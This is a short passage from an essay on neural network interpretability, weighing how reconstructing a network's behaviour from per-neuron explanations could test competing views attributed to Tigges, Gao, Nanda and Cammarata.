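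Rebuilding a whole network's behaviour from explanations of its parts would best test these views against each other. Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the recoverable damage when they replaced a neuron's strong activations, but errors could accumulate quickly if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once. Gao reported in late 2025 that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests of this general kind. If explanations of neurons began to score well on these tests, including on long tasks and in situations that the explanations weren't based on, Nanda's worry about combinations would be much weaker. If scores stayed near zero while the share of readable neurons approached 100%, Cammarata's comparison with a crossword would look mistaken.
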